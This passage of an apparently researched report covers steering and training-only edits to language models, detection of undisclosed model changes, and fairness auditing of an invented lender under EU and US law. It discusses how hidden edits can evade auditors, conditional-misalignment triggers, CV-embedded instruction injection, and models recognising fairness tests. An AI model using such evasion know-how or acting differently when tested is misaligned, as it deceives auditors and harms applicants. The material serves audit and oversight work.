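GUIDE, which uses no proxy labels, supports the same point. Its training rewards only the correct answer, with an extra term that pushes each gate towards fully open or fully closed. Instructions still changed what the model relied on. Dropping the proxy labels may well be an improvement, since the training no longer rewards wrong answers, but it does not remove the control over the model's internal features.

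### Tools that developers remove after training

Some methods come closer to being training-only. Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025. Developers first find the directions for an unwanted concept, then remove them from the activations while they train the model on new data. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, write the operation as

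h ← h − QQᵀh

where the columns of Q are the unwanted directions. With a single direction v, this is the ordinary ablation h − pv. It applies both when the model computes an answer and when the training works out how to adjust the weights, so the model can't learn to use those directions. After training, the developers take the ablation away. The directions become available again, but the weights have adapted to the new data without them.

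In preventative steering, developers add a vector for the unwanted trait during training, h ← h + αv, and remove it afterwards. For example, training on data with a lot of flattery would normally change a model's weights so that it flatters more. If the added vector already supplies the flattery, training changes the weights less in that direction. Once the vector is removed, the model flatters less than it would have if trained without it.

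| Method | What developers remove after training | What remains in use |
|---|---|---|
| FiLoRA | Proxy labels | Adapters, and gates that respond to instructions |
| GUIDE | No proxy labels to remove | Adapters, and gates that respond to instructions |
| Concept ablation fine-tuning | The ablation | Weights trained without the unwanted directions |
| Preventative steering | The added vector | Weights with less reason to learn the trait |

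Steering a model only during training can preserve more of what it learns than steering it afterwards. Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, taught a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model 1,000 facts about recent events. Ordinary training raised its accuracy on those facts from about 6% to 93%, but also made it more likely to invent things. Steering the finished model away from invention returned that tendency to its original level, but accuracy fell to 37%. Preventative steering, applied only during training, achieved the same reduction with 79% accuracy, and general knowledge scores held up.

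Riché and colleagues compared preventative steering and concept ablation in nine tests where the training data taught a wanted and an unwanted trait together, such as answering in French and giving reckless advice about extreme sports. Preventative steering was among the better existing methods at keeping the wanted trait while limiting the unwanted one. Concept ablation did less well on average, but the researchers had changed its procedure for finding directions, and the margins of error were wide.

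A lender might use either method to train a model on past loan decisions without teaching it the prejudices of the officers who made them. But none of these experiments involved lending, and a model that couldn't use neighbourhood during training might still learn the same prejudices through income or shopping habits.

The manager could also use a training-only tool to make a model neglect repayment history, by ablating the features that represent it during training and removing the ablation before deployment. This might not undo what the model already knew about repayment, but it could keep the new training from teaching the model to rely on it. The deployed system would contain no steering code or suspicious instruction. A training-only tool may therefore limit what a user can do, but also leave less evidence for an auditor to find.

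### Side effects stay in the weights

Unintended effects of preventative steering also persist after developers remove the steering vector. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) trained three models on data that encouraged them to make things up, with and without preventative steering. They then removed the vector and tested how often the models complied with harmful requests.

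| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded, trained without steering | Trained with the strongest steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% |

The vector was supposed to reduce invention, but the measured rate of invention was still at least 70% in every model. It had a much larger effect on refusals. That effect happened to be welcome here, perhaps because the steering counteracted training data that had weakened the models' refusals.

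Steering against flattery had less consistent effects. In the larger Qwen model, compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59% on one test and fell from 67% to 61% on another. General knowledge scores moved by no more than 2.1 points within any series of runs, so neither change could have been detected from them. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the smaller differences could be due to chance.

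An auditor can find out what ordinary steering does by switching it off. Preventative steering is applied only during training, so it can't be switched off afterward, and the developer has to keep a copy of the model trained without it for comparison. A fairness edit made with preventative steering could shift a lender's unrelated decisions, and without that copy nobody could trace the cause.

### What a training-only guarantee would need

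A developer who promises that a harmful behaviour was confined to training should deploy a model that has no switch for it. FiLoRA could probably meet this condition with one change. Its gates depend only on the instruction, so an operator who settled on a single instruction could calculate the gate values once, add the scaled adapters permanently to the frozen weights, and delete the separate adapters and the network that sets the gates. A later instruction to ignore the plot would then be an ordinary prompt, with no gates to change. Chung and colleagues don't report trying this, and it would remove the flexibility that is the method's main attraction. It wouldn't work in the same way for GUIDE, because GUIDE's gates also depend on the model's activations at each step, so no single set of gate values could be calculated in advance.

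Deleting the switch isn't enough if something else can trigger the behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mixture of harmless conversations and insecure computer code. Training on insecure code alone can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, and the harmless data seemed to prevent this. With 90% insecure code in the mixture, fewer than 0.4% of answers to a standard set of questions were harmful, but this rose to 25.0% when the prompt included an instruction to format answers like code. With the same instruction and 20% insecure code, it was 22.3%. Training on 10,000 harmless examples afterwards didn't fully remove the problem.

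The same researchers tested inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour during training, then remove the instruction afterwards. This resembles FiLoRA's pairing of certain instructions with wrong answers, except that FiLoRA keeps the instructions available. The models passed the standard tests, but the bad behaviour returned in response to the original instruction, harmless prompts with a similar form, and even some prompts that meant the opposite. Training on the model's own answers reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

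*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes a similar leak when developers tied bad behaviour to an invented word. Prompts without the word could still produce the behaviour. Ordinary English synonyms often triggered it too, though their effectiveness varied a lot between training runs.

A developer therefore has to search for triggers, beginning with the training instructions, their paraphrases and their opposites. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) could help narrow the search. It finds that prompts are better at reviving a suppressed behaviour when their activations are closer to those produced by the training instruction. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a possible repair, which is to restore the old instruction and train the model to give its normal answers anyway.

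Riché and colleagues also used an automated auditor, which held 20 ten-turn conversations with each model. The researchers then tried the most harmful prompts from every model on all the others. The auditor found no new triggers in models trained with two versions of their own method, which attaches an adapter that already has the unwanted trait and discards it after training. The researchers call this weak evidence that such triggers are absent or rarer, since the search could have missed some. Several of their models also still showed the unwanted trait when a prompt simply asked for it.

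For a lender, the equivalent would be to try many wordings, document formats and kinds of applicant, and check whether any of them revives the neighbourhood-based decisions. If none did, that could support a claim that the behaviour is hard to trigger, but it would not guarantee that nothing can trigger it.

It would also apply only to the model as the developer delivered it. Someone with the weights could subtract averages to find a new neighbourhood direction, or train a new adapter in a few hours, and the earlier tests would no longer apply to the model in use. A training-only promise depends on who can change the model after the tests and whether anyone else would know about the change.

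## Access limits, records and legal duties

An organisation can limit who changes its model, record each change, and let outsiders check that the model in use is the one they tested. These measures address misuse directly, but most restrain employees better than they restrain the people in charge.

| Safeguard | Who it restrains | What it would catch | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited permission to change internal settings | Staff without permission | A loan officer's unauthorised edit | The misuser has permission |
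| Approval by a second person | An employee acting alone | An edit nobody else has agreed to | The approver doesn't understand the edit, or shares the motive |
| Records of every intervention | Anyone who may have to justify an edit later | An edit with a false or missing reason | Someone leaves the edit out, or builds it into the weights |
| Signed model versions | Anyone without the signing key | A change made after approval | The key holder signs a biased version |
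| Checks on the model in use | The organisation running the model | A model that differs from the audited one | The audited model was already biased, or the change is too small to detect |

### Controls inside the organisation

Access limits have to cover everything that can change a feature's influence. For a system like FiLoRA, that includes the code, the adapters and the plain-language instruction that sets the gates.

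Requiring a second approval for changes is meant to prevent cases like Grok's. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports three incidents in 2025 in which X's version of Grok ran with an altered system prompt. xAI blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third. But xAI reportedly missed one of the changes, made in February, in review, even though it was a readable sentence. A steering vector is much harder to judge, so a request to approve one should include test results showing which decisions it changes.

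A useful record would list the feature, the layers, the strength, the applications affected, the purpose, the people who requested and approved the edit, and the dates it was active. For the invented lender, an entry might read "neighbourhood, strength doubled, all personal loans, from 3 March, to reduce defaults". An investigator could rescore the March applications with the edit switched off. The manager might give a false purpose, but it would be on record for someone to check. The software that runs the model should write these entries automatically, because a manager writing them by hand could leave one out.

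An automatic log of steering would still miss an edit that someone had trained into the weights. Signing the model's files can help detect such an edit. The lender computes a short code from the files and signs it with a secret key. The code changes if anyone alters the files, and the server runs only files with a valid signature. The signature has to cover the adapters, steering vectors, gate values, prompts and code as well as the weights.

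A valid signature identifies who approved a file, but not what the file does. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026) found that a shared steering vector could pass a check of its origin and still have harmful effects that its label didn't mention.

### Checking the model in use

A lender could give auditors one model and use another. Researchers have studied a similar problem, in which a company sells access to one model and secretly answers some requests with a cheaper one. How much a checker can detect depends mostly on how much access they have.

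A checker with the model's weights is in the best position to detect changes to it. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, but the checker can repeat the provider's random choices by using the same starting number, called a seed. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) rerun the provider's answers on a trusted copy with the same seed. More than 98% of tokens normally match, so frequent mismatches suggest that the provider has changed something.

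Checkers with less access can look for changes over time. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues repeatedly send a model the letter "x" and track the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens. The B3IT method, from *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the model's answers. It finds inputs for which two answers are almost equally likely, so that even a small change to the model can change which one it gives. *API-TAIL* (2026) instead measures how surprising each of a service's answers would be if the advertised model had written it. This requires a copy of that model, but no cooperation from the service.

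| Method | Change it looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DiFR | Weights compressed to 4 bits | AUC above 0.999 with 300 tokens |
| Probability tracking | Slight retraining, added noise, deleted weights | AUC 0.915 |
| B3IT | Slight retraining, added noise, deleted weights | AUC 0.90 |
| API-TAIL | Another model answering 10% of requests | Detected at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, with 200 requests |

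(AUC is the chance that a test ranks a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one. Guessing would score 0.5.)

These checks are cheap enough to run routinely. At the prices the researchers assumed, hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year with probability tracking and $2.20 with B3IT. Across 26 honest services, API-TAIL's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. B3IT detected eight lasting changes among 53 commercial services in 23 days. One of these changes matched the provider's public notice that it had redirected requests to a different model.

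None of these results shows how well the methods would detect steering. An edit strong enough to change many decisions should cause mismatches under DiFR, but a weak one might take far more samples to detect. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues found LoRA adapters hard to detect with every method they tried, and a lender could use an adapter to build in a bias. In one setting, API-TAIL never detected the substitution when an earlier release of the same model answered 10% of requests, and it detected only 7% of cases when that release answered 25%. A lightly steered model could resemble the original even more closely than an earlier release does.

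Detecting a change in a model also doesn't show that the change was harmful, since companies update their models for ordinary reasons. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (2026) adds that a check that is sensitive to changes isn't necessarily reliable against a provider determined to cheat. A rejected borrower can't send test questions to a lender's private model, so someone with legal authority would have to arrange access.

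Cryptographic proofs could offer stronger guarantees, but they are slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 44 minutes to produce a proof for a single token from a 7-billion-weight model. *TensorCommitments* (2026) proposes a lighter check and considers an attacker who tampers with activations.

An honest lender could also monitor its own model for unauthorised steering. In *SteeringFrames* (2026), a monitor that watched the direction of the steering raised an alarm on 91% to 100% of prompts, with the false alarm rate set at 5%. Monitors that watched random directions typically caught 6% to 49%, depending on the kind of steering, so the lender would have to choose in advance which directions to watch, such as race and neighbourhood. *Steering Awareness* (2025) trained models to report when they were being steered, and the best detection rate was 95.5% on concepts left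 out of training. The trained models were no better at resisting steering, and on one test of factual questions steering affected them more.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act treats some uses of AI as high-risk, whatever kind of model they rely on. These uses include assessing people's creditworthiness, selecting job applicants, pricing life and health insurance, and deciding who receives public benefits. Many medical systems also qualify as high-risk, under separate rules for regulated products. A chatbot that answers political questions generally isn't high-risk unless its purpose is to influence how people vote.

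Most duties for these systems don't apply yet. An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed them. The European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay was partly due to missing technical standards. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. The Act also largely exempts private companies' high-risk systems already in service when the rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly.

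The Act divides responsibility between the deployer, which uses a system, and the provider, which develops the system or has it developed and then supplies or uses it under its own name. A lender that builds its own credit system around an open model would probably be both.

Providers will have to design high-risk systems to allow effective human oversight and to log relevant events automatically, including those that could help identify risks or substantial modifications. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people with the authority to oversee the system, monitor how it works, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. A lender must also assess a credit-scoring system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, and tell applicants that the system is involved.

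These duties could require a record of steering, but the Act doesn't specifically require the record to state which feature was steered or how strongly. The standards still being prepared could add that requirement.

A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended definition of a substantial modification. The definition covers a change that was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment" (the check against the Act's requirements) and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A lender that bought a compliant system and then doubled the weight on neighbourhood would probably have made a substantial modification if the change affected the system's accuracy or its safeguards against bias. A small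 correction that the provider had planned for would not qualify.

### Why compute thresholds miss steering

Some of the Act's rules for general-purpose models depend on how much computing power training uses. Gipiškis and colleagues note that the Act presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under guidelines the European Commission issued in 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

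Steering comes nowhere near either threshold. Suppose a lender finds a neighbourhood direction by running 500 texts of 200 tokens each through a model with 7 billion weights. At about two calculations per weight for each token, this takes

2 × 7 billion × 100,000 = 1.4 × 10¹⁵ calculations,

about seven billion times fewer than 10²⁵. Even three hours of training an adapter on one H100 would use roughly a million times less than the threshold.

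Compute thresholds leave a smaller gap for lending than for public information. The rules for high-risk uses such as lending don't depend on compute, so an edit that takes little compute can still be a substantial modification if its effects are large enough. But a company could steer an open model to leave out political facts without crossing a compute threshold or falling under the high-risk rules.

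### What American law requires

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending on grounds that include race, sex and age. For decades, regulators also applied it to policies that appeared neutral but hurt a protected group without good reason, which lawyers call disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes the detailed rules, removed the disparate impact test with effect from 21 July 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, including deliberately using neighbourhood as a stand-in for race.

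NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* describes a lawsuit in Washington, D.C., that could overturn the rule. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) says that mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and that state laws are unaffected. The rule is therefore likely to have the most effect on credit cards, personal loans and most car loans.

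Lenders have a separate duty to explain why they refused credit, and an applicant can rely on it without proving anything about race or intent. A lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Those reasons must describe factors the lender actually used. Cooley lists three main changes in the CFPB's rule, and this duty isn't among them.

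Federal civil rights law bans both intentional discrimination and unjustified disparate impact in hiring. In April 2025, the president ordered federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, but applicants can still sue. Federal law doesn't generally require employers to explain a rejection. Some states go further than federal law. Illinois, for example, has barred employers since January 2026 from using AI with zip codes as a proxy for a protected group.

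Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law before it took effect. The old law would have required companies to take steps against algorithmic discrimination, but the new one focuses mainly on notice (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). The new law applies from 1 January 2027 to automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions, including lending and hiring, though a legal challenge by xAI could delay it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

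Colorado's new law requires companies to explain an unfavourable decision in plain language within 30 days. It also lets people have incorrect personal data corrected and ask for meaningful human review, according to the General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. The state attorney general enforces the law and, until 2030, must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing.

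The detailed rules were still in draft in late October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that businesses would have too little time to comply. The attorney general's office has said it will concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations", which could well include secretly penalising a neighbourhood.

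### The undisclosed neighbourhood edit

Suppose the manager at the invented lender doubles the neighbourhood term and tells nobody. The applicant whose score falls from 0.58 to 0.16 receives a letter that gives "insufficient income" as the reason. But income raised the score by 0.20, while neighbourhood lowered it by 0.84.

| Law | Is the lender in breach? | Does it apply in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
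| EU data protection law | Yes, if the lender hides neighbourhood's role when the applicant asks for an explanation | Yes |
| EU race equality law | Probably, if the edit disadvantages an ethnic group and the lender can't justify it | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Probably, if the lender fails to log, assess or oversee the change | High-risk duties begin in December 2027 |
| US duty to give reasons | Yes, because the letter leaves out the main reason | Yes |
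| US credit discrimination law | Yes, if the manager meant to disadvantage a protected group | Yes |
| US Fair Housing Act | Possibly, even without intent, if this is a home loan | Yes |
| Colorado's new law | Probably, if its explanation is equally misleading | From January 2027 |

The false letter is the clearest breach of American law. But an accurate letter wouldn't have to reveal the edit. The lender could list "neighbourhood" as the main reason without mentioning that it had doubled the feature's influence. Naming the neighbourhood would still alert the applicant, and perhaps a regulator, to possible redlining.

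The argument that penalising a neighbourhood is discriminatory is stronger under European law. In its 2015 *CHEZ* ruling, the EU's Court of Justice considered a Bulgarian company that put electricity meters six or seven metres up in a mostly Roma district and at normal height elsewhere. The court held that a practice affecting a whole district could amount to ethnic discrimination, even against a shopkeeper there who wasn't Roma. A lender that penalised a mostly minority neighbourhood could face a similar claim.

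A colleague who reads the code or the intervention records is best placed to discover the edit early. A regulator could demand those records, and an auditor could compare the deployed model with the approved version. Researchers and journalists might also notice a pattern in mortgage decisions, because US law requires many lenders to report them by census tract and race. But without inside access, they would struggle to tell a new internal edit from an ordinary change in lending policy.

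The applicant has access to much less information. In the United States, the letter gives the lender's stated reasons, and the applicant can get a copy of any credit report the lender relied on. A lawsuit could force the lender to hand over its code, test results and intervention records, but the applicant first needs enough evidence to bring a plausible claim. Colorado's bill, as introduced, created no new right for individuals to sue.

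In Europe, the applicant can request their personal data and, if the decision was fully automated, meaningful information about the logic behind it. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision, but that right will probably be of little use until the high-risk rules apply.

Old model versions may be the hardest evidence to recover. US lenders generally have to keep a consumer's application, and the information they used to assess it, for 25 months after notifying the applicant of the decision. It is less clear whether they also have to keep a steering vector used in the assessment. If the lender has deleted the vector, an investigator could have the whole application and still be unable to reproduce the score.

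### Trade secrets and confidential access

Lenders may object, with some reason, that disclosure would expose trade secrets and help people misuse the technology. Some services return token probabilities, and Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues point out that outsiders have used these to recover proprietary details of a model, including part of its weights. Publishing a list of effective steering directions could make misuse somewhat easier, and publishing an auditor's exact test cases could help a dishonest lender prepare for them.

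But the rejected applicant doesn't need to see the steering vector. An honest statement that neighbourhood was the main reason for the rejection, and that a different neighbourhood would have changed the decision, would reveal little about how the model works. A regulator or an approved auditor could examine the vector, the code and the full records in confidence.

European law already allows authorities and courts to examine trade secrets in confidence. The AI Act's confidentiality article, which has applied since August 2025, requires authorities to protect trade secrets they obtain while enforcing the Act. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that a customer refused a phone contract after an automated credit check was entitled to an understandable explanation of how the company had used their data. If the company claimed that the details were a trade secret,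 it had to give them to the court or data protection authority, which would decide how much the customer could see.

When access is confidential, the public depends on regulators having the staff and willingness to investigate. An agency that no longer looks for disparate impact might examine the edited model, find no evidence of intent, and close the case. Lenders could publish approval rates by neighbourhood and a summary of each intervention without revealing the numbers behind it. Outsiders could then question the agency's decision to close the case.

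## How to assess a deployment in a sensitive domain

Before a lender or a hospital relies on a model, someone should establish what information should affect the decision, what actually affects it, who could change that, and whether the system in use is the one they tested. Skipping any of these checks can make the others useless. For example, the invented lender's model could pass a fairness test in March, but if the manager doubled the neighbourhood term in April, the result might no longer hold.

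An assessment has to start with a list of what should and should not count in the decision, because the test results can't be interpreted without it. For a personal loan, the lender might write that repayment history, income and existing debts should count, and that race, sex and neighbourhood should not. The auditor can then look for evidence suppression among the factors that should count and bias amplification among those that should not.

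### Testing from inside the model

Most auditors change the text that a model reads and watch what happens to its decision. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, change the activations instead. If pushing a model along its gender direction moves its credit decisions, then something in those decisions depends on gender. Their audit has six steps:

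1. Describe the setting, including who will use the model, what it reads and what it decides.
2. Write down the requirements. For each concept, the decision should either ignore it or respond to it.
3. Build test cases that resemble the real inputs.
4. Use a separate set of texts to find the model's direction for the concept.
5. Steer the model along that direction on every test case, at several strengths, and record the outputs.
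6. Calculate how far the outputs moved and compare the result with the requirement.

To find the direction, the researchers weight each text by how strongly the model itself associates it with one side of the concept, such as masculine or feminine. In the fifth step, they move every input to a neutral point and then push it by a chosen amount λ:

h′ = h − ρv̂ + λv

Here v̂ is the direction scaled to length one, and ρ is the input's distance from the neutral point along it. The vector v is the same direction, rescaled so that values of λ from −1 to 1 cover roughly the range the model shows on ordinary text. The researchers try eleven values of λ and fit a straight line to the outputs. Its slope is the sensitivity score. For example, if the average probability of "bad credit" is 40% at λ = −1 (masculine), 37% at 0 and 34% at 1 (feminine), the score is −3 percentage points.

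A decision that should ignore gender passes if the score is close enough to zero, and one that should respond to repayment history passes if the score is large enough. The auditor has to choose both cut-offs. Cyberey and colleagues tested only concepts that should not affect the decision, so we can learn little about evidence suppression from their experiments.

Models with 7 or 8 billion weights, including some specialised in law, finance and medicine, performed four simulated tasks. In the trials, the model had to convict or acquit a defendant based only on something the defendant had said, either in African American English or in the English more common among white Americans. The credit task used 1,000 profiles of German loan applicants. For university admissions, the models read short profiles with grades and activities. For diagnosis, they answered medical exam questions about patients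 of different genders and ethnicities.

The credit results were different, but in admissions and diagnosis the researchers found little bias with either ordinary tests or steering, mostly under 1 percentage point. These low figures are reassuring about the method, because an audit that reported bias everywhere would be useless.

| Model | Gender stated in the profile | Strongly gendered names | Steering |
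|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | 1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 |

(Change in the rate of "bad credit" predictions, in percentage points. A minus sign means that the model rated women as safer borrowers than men.)

An auditor who only changed the stated gender would probably have passed Llama-3.1, and would have concluded that the finance model slightly favoured men. Steering suggested that both models favoured women. In a fourth model, Qwen2.5-7B, the methods gave roughly similar results. However, the columns aren't on quite the same scale, because the first two compare two groups of applicants, while the steering score is the change per unit of λ, and the full range from −1 to 1 is two units.

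The trial results are harder to interpret.

| Model | Dialect changed | Race stated | Steering, first direction | Steering, second direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | 3.21 | 2.69 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | 6.61 | 6.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| Saul-7B (legal) | 2.91 | −14.70 | 19.66 | 4.62 |

(Change in the conviction rate, in percentage points. A plus sign means more convictions for Black defendants.)

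When the prompt stated the defendant's race, every model convicted Black defendants less often, but steering toward the same concept made every model convict more often. Training may have made the models' answers more careful when a prompt mentions race openly, without removing the underlying association. Cyberey and colleagues add that the models often linked a sentence to a different group than its label indicated, which may explain why changing the dialect had so little effect.

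The two steering directions, which came from different sets of texts, gave the same sign of bias in all four models but not always a similar size. For Saul-7B, the score was 19.66 with one direction and 4.62 with the other, so an auditor who reported only one score would sound much more certain than the evidence justifies.

### Whether steering creates the bias it measures

A strong push on a model's internal features could make its decision depend on gender in a way that no real application would. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can happen in a tiny network that accepts an input if any of three units switches on. The inputs it normally accepts switch on the first or second unit, and the ones it rejects switch on none. The researchers subtracted the average rejected input from the average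 accepted one and added the difference to a rejected input. The network then accepted it, but only because the third unit switched on, which had not happened for any of the original inputs. When the researchers kept the edited activations within the normal range for accepted inputs, the network still rejected the input.

Grant and colleagues call this a hidden pathway. They also show that an edit can look harmless in one context and change the decision in another. They therefore recommend reporting how far an edit moves activations from their normal range and testing the edit in several contexts.

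Cyberey and colleagues have some evidence that their credit results are not an artefact of this kind. They scaled the steering to the model's own range, whereas the mortgage experiment used 40 times the natural difference. They also repeated the credit test without steering, adding first names to the profiles instead. With names that belong almost entirely to one sex, Llama-3.1 showed a gap of 4.26 points, close to the 5.11 from steering, so ordinary text can trigger much of the dependence on sex.

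But the gap fell to 1.26 points when the researchers included names that belong to the other sex up to a tenth of the time. Names exclusive to one sex may also suggest an applicant's age or ethnicity. The researchers made this comparison only for gender and credit, so the trial results lack similar support.

They also checked whether steering disturbed the rest of the application by estimating how much of the variation in the credit predictions came from each of the other variables, such as credit history. Steering changed these shares by at most 0.01 for the five most important variables, while adding names changed them by up to 0.07. Steering had a larger effect in admissions, where the share due to grades in Ministral-8B fell from 0.63 to as low as 0.58. This check is good evidence that steering mostly preserved the other variables' effects, but a hidden pathway could still add its own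 effect on top of them.

An auditor should therefore treat a high sensitivity score as a reason to look for ordinary inputs that produce the same bias. If the auditor finds none, the score still matters for misuse. A dependence that only steering can trigger won't harm applicants unless someone steers the model, but the manager could do that.

### A lending assessment from start to finish

Suppose an auditor assesses the lender's new model before launch and returns a month later to check the system that handles real applications. The lender and all its numbers are invented.

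The auditor begins with a paired test of 1,000 applications, submitting each one under two names that suggest different racial groups. The test uses the lender's full instructions and policy documents, because Karvonen and Marks found that a bias can appear with realistic prompts even when it doesn't with simple ones.

| | Approved under second name | Denied under second name |
|---|---|---|
| Approved under first name | 560 | 38 |
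| Denied under first name | 12 | 390 |

The lender approves 598 applications under the first name and 572 under the second, a gap of 26 in 1,000, or 2.6 percentage points. The 950 pairs with matching decisions contribute nothing to the gap. If the names made no difference, each of the other 50 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and the split would be close to 25 and 25. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from that:

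(38 − 12)² ÷ (38 + 12) = 676 ÷ 50 = 13.5

A value this large would occur by chance about twice in 10,000 tests (p ≈ 0.0002). The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 1.2 to 4.0 points, so the auditor can be fairly sure a gap exists but not of its exact size.

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap, but factors other than race could. Names also suggest class, age and immigrant background, and a single unusual name could produce most of the gap if the auditor used it often. Random variation in the model's answers could explain some of the 50 changed decisions, but not why they favour one name, because it would change decisions in both directions about equally. The auditor can measure this variation by submitting identical applications twice.

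The model may also behave better because it recognises a test. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) asked five current models to assess people for jobs, loans and emergency care, changing only their names. They found no significant difference in any of 36 comparisons, after correcting for the number of comparisons. But when the models had to rank candidates who were identical apart from their names, they tied them every time, and when asked what the request was for, they usually described it as a fairness test. The models also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby, so the ties don't show that they were hiding a preference.

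Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also varied the candidates' qualifications, balancing them across groups, so that no single request looked like a test. They planted biases of known size in some of the results to see whether their analysis would recover them. The analysis estimated a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but couldn't reliably distinguish the smallest planted gaps from zero. The lender's auditor should also plant known biases, because a finding of "no bias" only rules out biases large enough for the test to detect.

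The auditor should also swap the neighbourhood data in applications and compare the reasons given for each denial. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, gave four small models 8,373 real mortgage applications from areas with large minority populations. Each model saw every application twice, once with its original neighbourhood data and once with data from a mostly white area of similar income. Three of the models denied the original version more often, by as much as 20.6 percentage points. The fourth, Mistral-7B, showed almost no gap in its decisions but a large one in its reasons. For mostly Hispanic areas of New York, it gave the reason "other", which an applicant can't correct or dispute, in 51.3% of denials, compared with 7.7% when the same applications had data from a mostly white area.

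The applications in that study lacked credit scores, which may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood. Even so, anti-bias instructions did not reliably correct the bias. Telling the models to follow fair-lending law widened one model's average gap from 4.1 to 6.8 points.

Next, the auditor checks who can change the model's behaviour by trying to change it from an ordinary loan officer's account. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) reports a test of hiring systems in which staff without permission asked the model to override its decision. These requests succeeded about 65% of the time, and instructions hidden in CVs succeeded about 96% of the time. Clear permission rules, with the CV marked off from the instructions, cut these rates to 1% and below 6% respectively. Those rules apply to requests that reach the model as text. Someone who edits the model's activations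 bypasses them, so the lender's software has to block such edits separately.

A month after launch, the auditor checks whether the system handling real applications still responds to evidence that should count. The auditor takes 200 applications that both this system and the audited one have denied, adds proof of a repaid debt to each, and submits them again. As a control, the auditor also submits each application with a page of neutral text of the same length in place of the proof.

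| Added page | Denials reversed, audited system | Denials reversed, served system |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of a repaid debt | 160 of 200 (80%) | 90 of 200 (45%) |
| Neutral text | 10 of 200 (5%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |

The control is necessary because any added text can change an answer. In the medical cases of *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), inserting repeated, irrelevant or paraphrased text changed 8.3% to 31.7% of answers, depending on the model and the kind of text. At the lender, neutral text reverses 5% of denials in both systems, so the effect of adding text can't explain a difference of 35 percentage points.

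Chance can't plausibly explain it either. McNemar's test works here too, because both systems assessed the same files. The audited system upheld only 40 denials, so the served system reversed at most 40 that the audited system didn't. If it reversed all 40, the audited system reversed 110 that the served system didn't, and the statistic is 70² ÷ 150, or 32.7. If it reversed fewer of those 40, the statistic would be larger.

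The result points to a change that the lender hasn't disclosed, but not necessarily to a steering edit or bad intentions. The lender could have installed a new version of the model, reworded the prompt or raised the score needed for approval. The software that reads documents might also be failing on the added page.

Comparing scores helps narrow down the cause. If the proof raises the average score by 0.30 in the audited system but only 0.15 in the served one, the served system is giving the evidence less weight or failing to read it. If it adds 0.30 in both, a stricter cut-off is more likely. The auditor should then compare the signed files and intervention records, and rerun the 200 applications with any internal edits switched off. If the number of reversals returns to 160, the edits caused the difference.

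### Medicine, hiring and public information

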